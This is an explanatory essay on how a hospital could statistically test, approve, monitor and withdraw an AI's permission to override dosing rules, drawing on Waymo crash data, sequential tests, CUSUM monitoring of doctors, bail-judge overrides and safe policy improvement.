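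Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had failures of this kind in 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November three of the company's cars entered the same construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Similar incidents in May had already led to corrective actions, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes, and barred them from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, whereas nobody would have stopped drivers in Phoenix because three human drivers had made this mistake in California.

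A hospital might have a second, different AI check the first. If each missed one dangerous override in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli dispute the assumption that such mistakes are independent, even for programs written by separate teams, and argue that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. Two AIs that learned from similar medical data could easily miss the same dangerous overrides. The second AI may still catch many errors, but the hospital can't multiply the two rates without evidence about how often both fail on the same case.

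### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026 Waymo had almost as many driverless miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles on city streets and compares them with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, they had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58.

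Chance cannot explain differences this large, though a biased comparison might explain part of them. For example, Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also checked part of the record. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This smaller reduction is consistent with Waymo's figure for injury crashes, since many of the crashes IIHS counted injured nobody.

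Waymo's results for single cities show why the number of miles matters. It reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so by the rule of three its rate is at most about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore doesn't show that the cars are safer than people.

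The whole record has the same weakness when it comes to deaths. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it gives no separate count of fatal crashes. At the national rate of 2013, human driving would have caused about three deaths over this distance. If Waymo had no fatal crashes, the bound would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly equal to the national rate. If all three of its most serious crashes were fatal, the bound would be about 2.9. The deaths alone therefore can't tell us whether the cars are much safer than people or somewhat more dangerous. (The national rate is also a poor benchmark, since it includes freeways and rural roads.)

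The low rate of serious injuries is some evidence that deaths are rare too, because many kinds of crash cause both. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused all of these crashes, so they provide little evidence about fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

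Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw definitive conclusions about the current cars. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent, and that dividing them by version would leave too few miles per version for a reliable comparison. Both points are fair, and together they mean the newest version always has the least evidence behind it.

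Finally, the comparison leaves out freeways, where California found the cars to be an imminent hazard. Including freeway driving might not have revealed the hazard. Waymo says the recent incidents there caused no collisions or injuries, so each would have counted as a case without failure.

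## Testing while the cases come in

The bounds in the last section hold only if the hospital decides in advance how many overrides to count. Few hospitals would stick to that number. Results arrive every day, and someone has to check them in case the AI is harming patients. Once the record looks good, there is pressure to stop counting and grant permission.

Suppose the hospital recalculates the 95% bound after every override and grants permission the first time the bound falls below 1 in 10,000. An AI whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 gets a new chance to pass after each death, so its chance of having passed by 77,500 overrides is almost 11% instead of 5%.

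Statisticians call this optional stopping. The recorded death rate drifts above and below the true rate, and the hospital stops when the recorded rate happens to be low. If the hospital were willing to keep testing indefinitely, the AI would be certain to pass eventually. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) describes the same problem among scientists who check their results after every few subjects, and uses the phrase "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It points out that nobody can enforce a ban on looking. A test that stays valid however often people look is more practical.

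### Wald's test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed such a test, called the sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable failure rate, and after each case calculates how much more likely the record so far would be at the acceptable rate than at the unacceptable one.

Deaths are too rare for a short example, so take wrong overrides instead. While the AI is on trial it only proposes overrides, and a panel of pharmacists marks each proposal right or wrong. A wrong-override rate of 0.1% would be acceptable and 1% would not. The hospital wants at most a 5% chance of approving an AI with the 1% rate, and at most a 5% chance of refusing one with the 0.1% rate. The ratio is

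(0.999/0.99)^clean cases × (0.001/0.01)^wrong overrides

so each clean case multiplies it by about 1.009 and each wrong override divides it by 10. The hospital approves the AI when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), refuses it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps testing.

An AI that makes no mistakes is approved after 326 cases. Each wrong override adds about 254 clean cases to that requirement, so an AI that makes its first mistake after 300 clean cases drops back to where it was after 46. One mistake can't end the test, but two within about the first 180 cases lead to refusal.

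A fixed-length test with similar error rates would need 628 cases and allow up to two wrong overrides. It can end early only if the AI makes a third wrong override and so fails. Wald's test takes about 414 cases on average if the AI is good and 247 if it is bad. Wald proved that no test with error rates this low can take fewer cases on average at both named failure rates.

The saving can be larger. Ramdas and Wang compare the two methods on a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. With 5% error rates, the best fixed test takes 280 tosses, while a slightly cautious version of Wald's test takes about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. The fixed test also declares the coin biased after 154 heads, even though a fair coin is slightly more likely to produce that result. Similarly, the 628-case test could approve an AI whose record is only 2.9 times as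 likely at the good rate as at the bad one, while Wald's test always requires a ratio of at least 19.

But approval doesn't show that the AI's error rate is 0.1%. An AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases, five times the acceptable rate, would pass about 38% of the time. The test makes it unlikely that an approved AI has an error rate of 1% or more, so the hospital should set the unacceptable rate at the point where it would refuse permission. Moving the two rates closer together makes the test longer. With an acceptable rate of 0.5% and an unacceptable rate of 1%, the hospital would need 585 clean cases to approve the AI.

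Testing case by case does not avoid the rule of three either. If the acceptable death rate is 1 in 100,000 and the unacceptable one is 1 in 10,000, approval takes about 32,700 overrides without a death, or nearly 22 months at 50 a day, and each death adds about 25,600 overrides. An AI with the acceptable death rate would need about 42,000 on average. That is well below the 63,000 needed for a fixed test that allows two deaths, but it would still take more than two years.

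### The same test as a bet

You can also think of the ratio as the money held by someone who starts with 1 and bets that the AI is good enough. Each clean case multiplies the money by about 1.009, and each wrong override cuts it to a tenth. If the AI is wrong exactly 1% of the time, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.00909 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the AI is wrong more often, the bettor loses on average. If it is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the money typically doubles about every 100 cases.

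The stake at any moment is an *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the system is not good enough. By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with 1, can't go into debt and never has the odds in their favour has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long they play. If more than 1 in 20 such bettors could reach 20 and walk away, the average final stake across all bettors would exceed 1, which is impossible when the odds never favour them.

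So the hospital can check the stake after every case and grant permission as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of approving a bad AI. Reaching 20 takes 332 clean cases, compared with 326 for Wald's figure of 19. Wald's figure is an approximation, and a bad AI would reach it slightly more than 5% of the time.

The rule of three is also a bet of this kind. A bettor who stakes everything on the AI making no mistakes reaches 20 after 299 clean cases, but loses everything at the first wrong override and cannot recover. If the hospital waits 33 cases longer, it can use a test that a good AI can still pass after a mistake.

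In *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, Brannath and Fischer (2026) note that this is Wald's test without the lower limit. The hospital never has to refuse an AI, but it can stop the trial whenever it likes and resume later. Suppose one hospital stops at a stake of 8, which takes 230 clean cases. A second hospital that tests the same AI on similar patients can start from 8 and needs only 102 more clean cases. Brannath and Fischer show that tests of this kind are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that clinical trials have used for some 30 years, which let researchers change a trial's size partway through. The two differ mostly in emphasis. Trial designers usually try to use the whole 5% error allowance, while e-value tests often leave some unused in return for the freedom to continue.

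If the hospital began with 10% confidence that the rate was 0.1% and otherwise expected 1%, a stake of 20 would raise its confidence to only 69%. A stake of 20 therefore doesn't mean the AI is 95% likely to be good.

Ville's inequality applies even when cases aren't independent, as long as a bad AI's risk on each new case, given everything that has happened so far, is at least the unacceptable level. Faults that cause deaths in batches break this condition, so the last section's AI with the rare faulty update would usually pass this test too.

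### Trainees, surgeons and Harold Shipman

For more than twenty years, medicine has used sequential tests to assess doctors. The usual form is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running score that moves up or down after each case and triggers a decision when it crosses a limit. An ordinary CUSUM assumes that the doctor is competent and detects signs of decline. Beginners would set it off constantly, so Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, developed a learning-curve CUSUM, which assumes that the trainee is not yet competent and signals when there is enough evidence that this has changed.

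Ward, Hancox and colleagues, in *The learning curve to achieve satisfactory completion rates in upper GI endoscopy*, applied it to 1,255 British trainees who had carried out 243,555 examinations of the gullet, stomach and upper bowel. An examination counted as a failure if the trainee needed physical help to get the endoscope far enough. With an acceptable failure rate of 5%, an unacceptable rate of 10%, and a 10% chance of error in either direction, more than 90% of trainees had qualified by their 200th examination. That supports the British requirement of 200, but half of the trainees who qualified had done so by their 131st, so a fixed number holds back people who learn quickly. It may also let through some who haven't learned by the time they reach it.

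The choice of failure rates greatly affects how many people qualify. Campbell, Hecker and colleagues (2014), in *Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill*, had six students each try 60 times to place a catheter in a model of a dog's leg. With 10% as the acceptable failure rate and 25% as the unacceptable one, three students qualified, after 26, 32 and 48 attempts. When the rates were raised to 25% and 50%, five students qualified on the same results.

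Some of these tests are also very short. In *Laparoscopic ultrasound eXAmination*, Giudice, Moro and colleagues (2026) report that six surgeons became competent at a type of ultrasound within two to five examinations, where a 30% failure rate counted as unacceptable. But a surgeon who failed 30% of the time would have a 49% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

One reason not to copy the trainees' test for an AI is that it gives a bad performer unlimited fresh starts. The score in a learning-curve CUSUM can't fall below zero, so a trainee who starts badly doesn't have to make up for every early failure. This is sensible for people, who improve with practice, but it meant that Campbell and colleagues could state a false-approval rate (14%) only for a run of 60 attempts. If the hospital never let the AI's stake fall below 1, an AI with a 1% wrong-override rate would reach 20 after about 2,600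 cases on average, without having improved.

For qualified doctors, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a version of Wald's test could have raised the alarm in two notorious British cases: heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, with data from 1984 to 1995, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. The test adjusts for how likely each patient was to die anyway. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives a formula for a closely related CUSUM. If it is set to detect a doubling in the odds of death, a death adds 0.68 to the score when the patient's expected risk was 1%, and 0.43 when it was 30%. Survival subtracts 0.01 for the first patient and 0.26 for the second.

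Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have signalled a problem at Bristol once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. For Shipman, it could have done so in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and which death rate they took as normal. They also applied it to a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation.

The 1985 date is 13 years before Shipman's arrest. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that the 65th of his 215 confirmed victims died in January 1986, so about 150 deaths came after the test could have caught him. But nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors at the time. The two possible dates are 12 years apart because they come from different data and comparisons, and refining the test itself would not settle which to choose.

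False alarms are the other difficulty. The inquiry into Shipman's crimes commissioned a trial of CUSUM monitoring on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Shipman and 11 others set off the alarm. Thomas (2003) reported in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that the researchers expected the other 11 to be false alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best later wrote that many of these doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates. At the same frequency, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would flag nearly 300 innocent ones. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating a signal as a reason to investigate. The same arithmetic applies to approvals. If 20 bad AIs each take a test with a 5% chance of approving a bad AI, on average one will pass.

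Alarms used this way can be valuable. Since 2007, English hospitals have received monthly CUSUM alerts covering 122 diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, by the group that runs the system, credits the system with a critical part in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

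### Sequential tests of AI systems

An auditor who wants to find an AI's weaknesses quickly chooses each case based on the results so far. The audit's overall failure rate is then meaningless, because the auditor has deliberately looked for hard cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-values to draw valid conclusions from such a search. The auditor bets against the claim that the AI meets a minimum standard in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. Before each case, the auditor picks a group where the AI looks weak. If the stake reaches 20, the AI fails the audit.

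One of their tests used an AI that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. They had human annotations for 81 notes in 28 categories. The AI's output matched the annotations 88% of the time overall, but from 58% to 100% depending on the category. The standard was 83%. The automated auditor wasn't told which categories were weak, but it learned to concentrate on them and needed fewer cases than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

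In some experiments, Zhou and colleagues needed only about 20 cases to reach a conclusion, because the failures were common. A bettor who already knew about the category with 58% agreement would need about 17 cases on average to reach the threshold of 20. No method could work this quickly for a death rate of 1 in 10,000, since 20 cases would almost never include a death. Patients with failing kidneys, who make up 5% of the dosing AI's patients, would be just enough of a group for this audit to cover.

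Passing the audit is harder than failing it. Zhou and colleagues run a second bet against the claim that the auditor's search will eventually find a weak group. They prove that this bet can't usefully begin until the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance, because a search that has found nothing may still succeed. A pass also depends on how good the auditor is. In simulations where the AI had a weak group, the auditors with fixed plans often missed it and the AI passed. The hospital should therefore be wary of a pass from an auditor chosen by the developer, even if the statistics are sound.

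Sequential tests can also monitor a single task while an AI agent is working on it. Developers often use a second model, a verifier, to score each step, but a low score doesn't come with a known chance of being wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into a test. It uses a few hundred past tasks to estimate how much more likely a given sequence of scores is when the agent ends up failing than when it succeeds. It then sets a limit that only a chosen share of successful tasks, say 5%, would ever cross. In experiments with six datasets and three agents, the test controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than using the verifier's scores directly. On one dataset, stopping flagged tasks early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes).

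The dosing AI could use a similar method to hand doubtful cases back to a pharmacist. But the method limits only how often it interrupts good work. It doesn't guarantee catching any particular share of bad overrides, and it will catch few if the verifier can't tell good ones from bad. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can reverse the method to limit missed failures instead of false alarms. That seems the better choice when a missed failure could kill someone and a false alarm takes five minutes of a pharmacist's time.

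### Why withdrawal needs its own test

Once the AI has permission, the hospital could keep the same bet running and withdraw permission if the stake fell far enough. This would work badly because gains from earlier good performance would delay the withdrawal. After a year of 50 overrides a day at a wrong-override rate of 0.1%, the stake would be extremely large. If the rate then rose to 2%, bringing the stake back down to 1 would take about 3,300 more overrides, 66 of them wrong, over more than two months.

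A test for withdrawing permission should start from the opposite assumption, that the AI is still good, and should keep old successes from offsetting new errors. An ordinary CUSUM does both. Each wrong override multiplies the evidence against the AI by 10, and each clean case divides it by about 1.009. Whenever the evidence falls below 1, the hospital resets it to 1. If the hospital suspends permission when the evidence reaches 150, it would catch the same rise to 2% after about 150 overrides on average (three days), about three of which would be wrong. An AI that stayed at 0.1% would set off a false alarm about once in 50,000 overrides, or every 2.7 years.

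The floor that made the trainees' test too lenient is useful here because it stops the AI from building up credit for past successes that could hide recent failures. Some hospitals already divide testing this way for people. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* describes a fertility clinic that judged trainees with a learning-curve CUSUM and senior doctors with continuous monitoring.

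A false approval also does more harm than a false alarm. It may expose patients to a bad AI for months, whereas a false alarm sends the ward back to the dosing table while someone investigates. Patients lose the benefit of good overrides for a few days, but that is a small loss compared with missing a real decline. The hospital can therefore accept more false alarms than false approvals. If the investigation confirms a decline, the hospital should still make the AI earn permission again under the stricter test, since otherwise the AI would regain it after any short run of good luck.

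The withdrawal test should count wrong overrides as well as deaths. With death rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, it would take at least three deaths to reach the same limit of 150, and a hospital should suspend the AI before the third.

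## Comparing an override with what the rule would have done

The tests in the last section assume that someone can mark each override right or wrong, which is often impossible. Suppose the dosing AI keeps the drip running when the table requires a pause, and the patient goes home well. The patient might have done just as well with the pause. Nobody can treat the same patient both ways, so the hospital never sees what would have happened if the AI had followed the table.

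This leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose the AI overrides the table for 1,000 patients, and 20 of them have a serious bleed or clot. With the same record, the overrides could have caused 20 injuries, if none of the patients would have come to harm under the table, or prevented 980, if all of them would have.

Comparing patients for whom the AI overrode the table with those for whom it followed the table doesn't help much, because the AI chose who went into each group. It may have overridden the table mostly for healthier patients. If 2% of them came to harm but only 1% would have under the table, the overrides doubled the harm, even though the rate was 5% among patients for whom the AI followed the table.

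*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that a safe outcome after a self-driving car brakes doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Braking changes what happens next, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This is usually done in a simulator, and the answer depends on the simulator used.

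Sometimes a later fact settles the question. If a nurse promptly draws a second blood sample from the other arm, the result shows whether the first one was false, whatever the pump did in the meantime. The second result is better evidence than the patient's recovery because it tests the AI's reason for the override. Many overrides can't be checked this way, such as when the AI raises the rate because it expects a clot.

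### Judges who overrode an algorithm

Bail decisions are a good example, though here people override an algorithm. In one large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, an algorithm adds up points for things like age and past convictions and recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges may override it for any reason. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

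The law required these judges to release most people while limiting misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. Jailed defendants can do neither, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Depending on whether you assume the best or the worst about all of them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The court's rota allowed a better estimate because it assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. They estimated that misconduct would have been 14.7% if the court had released all defendants. The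 same method gave 13.8% for only the defendants whom the algorithm would release, and they repeated it at other cutoffs on the risk score.

They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This matters because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even if the judge is no better at telling who is dangerous.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Misconduct among the people they released was 15.9%, higher than it would have been if the court had released everyone.

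The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar years of experience. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the algorithm used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Some bail cases do justify an override, then, but most judges can't identify them.

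These results depend on extending a trend beyond most of the data. A different way of fitting the trend puts misconduct under universal release at 13.5% instead of 14.7%. But the main conclusion holds up well. When Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

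For a hospital, the more worrying result is that the study generally couldn't tell reliably whether a particular judge was better than the algorithm, even though the judges averaged about 610 cases each, including about 110 overrides. Skill did persist, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but this was only detectable across the whole group.

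### Shadow mode

The safest way to start is to run the AI in shadow mode, where the table still decides and the AI only records what it would have done. The hospital learns how often the AI would override the table and why, and pharmacists can review the proposals before any patient is exposed to one.

Shadow mode also shows how patients do when the hospital follows the table in cases where the AI would depart from it. Their rate of harm limits how much overrides could help. If 3 of 1,000 such patients come to harm, the AI could prevent at most three injuries per 1,000 overrides. The hospital might decide that this benefit isn't worth the risk and not allow overrides.

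But shadow mode can't show what the overrides would have done to those patients. An AI that often proposed fatal overdoses would cause no deaths in shadow mode, so the rule of three can't be used to bound its death rate from a thousand clean shadow cases. The record also becomes less relevant after the first disagreement. If the AI would have kept the drip running at noon but the nurse paused it, the six o'clock blood test reflects the pause, and the AI's proposal at six responds to a situation the AI would not have created.

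To judge the table fairly, the hospital should hide the AI's proposals from staff, but this also raises an ethical problem. If the AI detects that a blood sample is unusable, withholding the warning could harm the patient. A hospital could reasonably show staff the most urgent warnings and leave those cases out of the comparison, but the AI may be most useful in those cases.

### Random assignment

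The most direct remedy is to randomize the overrides. The AI records each override it proposes, and a random draw then determines whether the pump follows the AI or the table. The two groups of patients will be alike on average, so a larger difference in outcomes than chance would produce comes from the overrides. The trial can leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the table, since both choices are the same.

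This works well for common harms. Suppose 3% of these patients have a serious bleed or clot when the hospital follows the table, and 2% when it follows the AI. The hospital would need about 7,600 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 a day, that would take five months. But detecting a fall in deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would require about 940,000 disagreements, which would take more than 50 years. A trial can therefore measure the ordinary benefit of an override, the *b* in the break-even formula, but evidence about deaths has to come from elsewhere.

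Randomised trials of medical AI are practical, as one of AI assistance in Kenya has shown, but they have limits besides size. If a pharmacist can see that a sample is worthless, it would be wrong to follow the table because of a random draw. The hospital should exclude such cases, but then the trial provides no evidence about them. Staff may also learn from the AI. If nurses see it reject samples taken from the arm with the drip, they may start using the other arm for every patient. The table then works better, and the trial understates the AI's benefit.

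### Re-weighting past decisions

A hospital may already have years of records in which staff sometimes departed from the table. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how a different policy, meaning a different way of choosing actions, would have performed. The usual method gives each past case a weight:

weight = (chance that the new policy takes this action) / (chance that the old policy took it)

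Suppose staff faced 1,000 suspect blood samples. They paused the drip 90% of the time and kept it running 10%, whereas the AI would always keep it running. The 900 pauses get a weight of zero and the other 100 cases a weight of 10, so those 100 represent all 1,000. If four of the 100 patients bled, the estimated bleeding rate under the AI is 4%. But with only 100 informative cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%.

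The method fails where the old policy never tried the action. If staff always paused the drip, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, however much data they collected. A log from staff who always followed a fixed procedure is therefore the least useful kind for deciding whether to depart from it.

Even when staff did depart from the table, they may have had reasons that aren't in the chart. A nurse may have kept the drip running because the patient looked well and had no bruises. Those patients were at lower risk than average, so the AI would look better than it is. The bail study had the same problem, but here there is no rota to solve it.

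The problem is worse for sequences of decisions because the weights multiply. If staff agreed with the AI half the time, independently at each of ten decisions, only about 1 patient in 1,000 would receive the whole course of treatment the AI would have chosen.

### An algorithm that departs only where it has evidence

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives an explicit procedure for deciding when to depart from an old policy. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in each situation in a log of past decisions. If an action appears fewer than a threshold of *N* times in a situation, the new policy must give it the same probability there as the old policy did. The algorithm moves all the remaining probability in that situation to the action with the best estimated results among those that meet the threshold. It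 then re-estimates the results under the new policy and repeats until nothing changes.

Say the log has 1,000 suspect samples, the threshold is 100, and patients did best when the drip kept running:

| Action | Times in the log | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the drip | 700 | 70% | 0% |
| Keep it running | 250 | 25% | 95% |
| Halve the rate | 50 | 5% | 5% |

The chance of halving the rate stays at 5% because 50 cases are too few to judge that action. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may take an uncertain action less often than before, but never more often. In this example, it would keep the drip running every time. The variant lacks the mathematical guarantee, but it was usually safer and better in their experiments.

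The guarantee for the main version is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by no more than

ζ = (4*V*/(1 − γ)) √((2/*N*) ln(2*SA*·2^*S*/δ)) − *G*

*S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions, *V* the largest total value (good or bad) that a course of treatment can have, and γ how much each later step counts relative to the one before it. *G* is the apparent improvement in the log. Raising the threshold fourfold halves the first term, which represents uncertainty, but it also leaves more pairs under the old policy, which reduces the possible improvement.

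*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened the mathematics considerably, but the guarantee still requires over 10 million cases of every pair for a problem with 100 situations and four actions. That would give 90% confidence of losing no more than 0.1, where *V* is 1. If all 50 of the hospital's daily cases belonged to a single pair, collecting enough for that pair would take almost 550 years.

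In practice, people choose the threshold by trial and error. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values between 5 and 20. In one experiment they generated 100,000 logs from a simple game on a 25-square grid and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning often produced terrible policies because some actions appeared only once or twice and happened to go well. The new algorithm almost always did at least as well as the old policy, but did slightly worse when the threshold was low and the log was very small.

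That is decent evidence that counting helps, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 10 in a hospital, because we can learn almost nothing about rare deaths from ten clean cases. The guarantee also covers only average results, so even with enough data it wouldn't keep deaths below a separate limit.

### A softer version, and rare situations

A fixed threshold of 100 cases treats an action with 99 past cases as unknown and one with 100 as known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a budget for changes. The new policy may change how often it takes any action, but each change uses some of the budget, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of past cases. The same share of the budget therefore allows twice as large a change to an action with 400 past cases as to one with 100.

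Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that this was provably safe under an assumption about how uncertainty spreads from one step to the next. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the assumption fails in general, because a common situation can lead to many rarer ones. If any of ten equally likely conditions can follow a suspect sample, the log has a tenth as many cases of each condition as of suspect samples, and the uncertainty about each is about three times as large.

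Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the old one in every situation, judged by the results observed after each action. The repaired version still needs huge amounts of data before its guarantee is useful, and another version, which has no guarantee, performed best in their tests.

All of these methods stay close to the old policy in rare situations. If the log has only three patients with failing kidneys and a suspect sample, the threshold version follows the table for the fourth such patient. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024), the policy explicitly returns "defer" unless the log contains a better action that people have tried often enough.

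This is a sensible default, but it excludes the kind of case that makes people want overrides. Meehl's professor with the broken leg, for example, would never reach the threshold. The algorithm departs from the rule only in common situations where the rule does badly, so it is more useful for finding amendments to the rulebook than for recognising exceptions.

Treating similar cases as the same would raise the counts. Laroche and colleagues did this in a helicopter simulation, using the distance between states to measure similarity. This is harder with patients, because a patient whose blood was drawn from the arm with the drip is almost identical on most measures to one whose blood was drawn from the other arm, but the two need opposite treatments.

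### What the log must hold

All of these methods depend on details that an ordinary incident log leaves out. For each decision, the hospital should record the chart as the AI saw it, the software version, what the table prescribed, what the AI proposed and what the pump did. The log should also include the probability used if the final choice was random, or the reason if a member of staff made it. Finally, it should record the outcome and whether reviewers judged the decision from a later fact, such as a second blood sample, or from their own opinion of what would have happened.

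The log should also distinguish wrong overrides from missed ones. Salako and Muhammad show how much this distinction can matter for a safety monitor that checks each move a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly, which corresponds to a wrong override by the dosing AI, or allow a dangerous move, which corresponds to a missed one.

The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and certain that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 1 in 10¹⁵. Using conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor then draws the most pessimistic conclusion these beliefs allow. As long as nothing goes wrong, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

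Suppose the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier 95% confidence. If the log also records which kind of error it was, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more. And if the assessor can set a minimum only for the two kinds of failure together, not for each one, no number of correct decisions is enough.

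More information makes recovery harder here because a good monitor might make nearly all its errors by intervening needlessly. Such a monitor would almost never allow a dangerous move, so allowing one is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An unlabelled error is much weaker evidence, because it could be a needless intervention. The analysis of the log without labels is as pessimistic as that log permits, but the missing label hides a worse possibility.

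Salako and Muhammad handle an unlabelled log by working out the result for every possible combination of labels and using the worst. With two unlabelled failures there are three combinations: two needless interventions, two dangerous moves, or one of each. This keeps the conclusion cautious, but it can leave the assessor with no confidence. The method also doesn't help if the labels are wrong, which their model doesn't cover.

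The thousandfold gap comes from extreme assumptions, particularly that a good monitor might make one kind of error only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. An assessor with evidence that both kinds happen at similar rates would find a smaller gap. Still, the kind of failure is easy to record at the time and may be impossible to work out years later.

To find missed overrides, the hospital can ask pharmacists to review a random sample of cases where the AI followed the table. If they find none in 300 cases, the rule of three puts the rate of missed overrides below about 1%, provided the pharmacists would have recognised one.

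## What overrides of clinical decision support have shown

Hospitals have already logged millions of departures from written rules, nearly all of them by people. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against a database of rules and shows an alert if one applies. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert by dismissing it.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the drug alert system at 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. The system had about 5,000 rules for drug interactions, divided into three levels. If a combination could kill, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could override the alert but had to choose a reason from a list, such as a promise to monitor the patient. For lesser risks, the alert appeared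 without interrupting the doctor.

The rules that trigger alerts use little information about the patient, so most alerts are false alarms. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged only 28 of them relevant to the patient's condition. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher for other drugs. Doctors may also have good reasons to override an alert that the software can't take into account. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* notes that many overrides are based on clinical knowledge outside the structured record.

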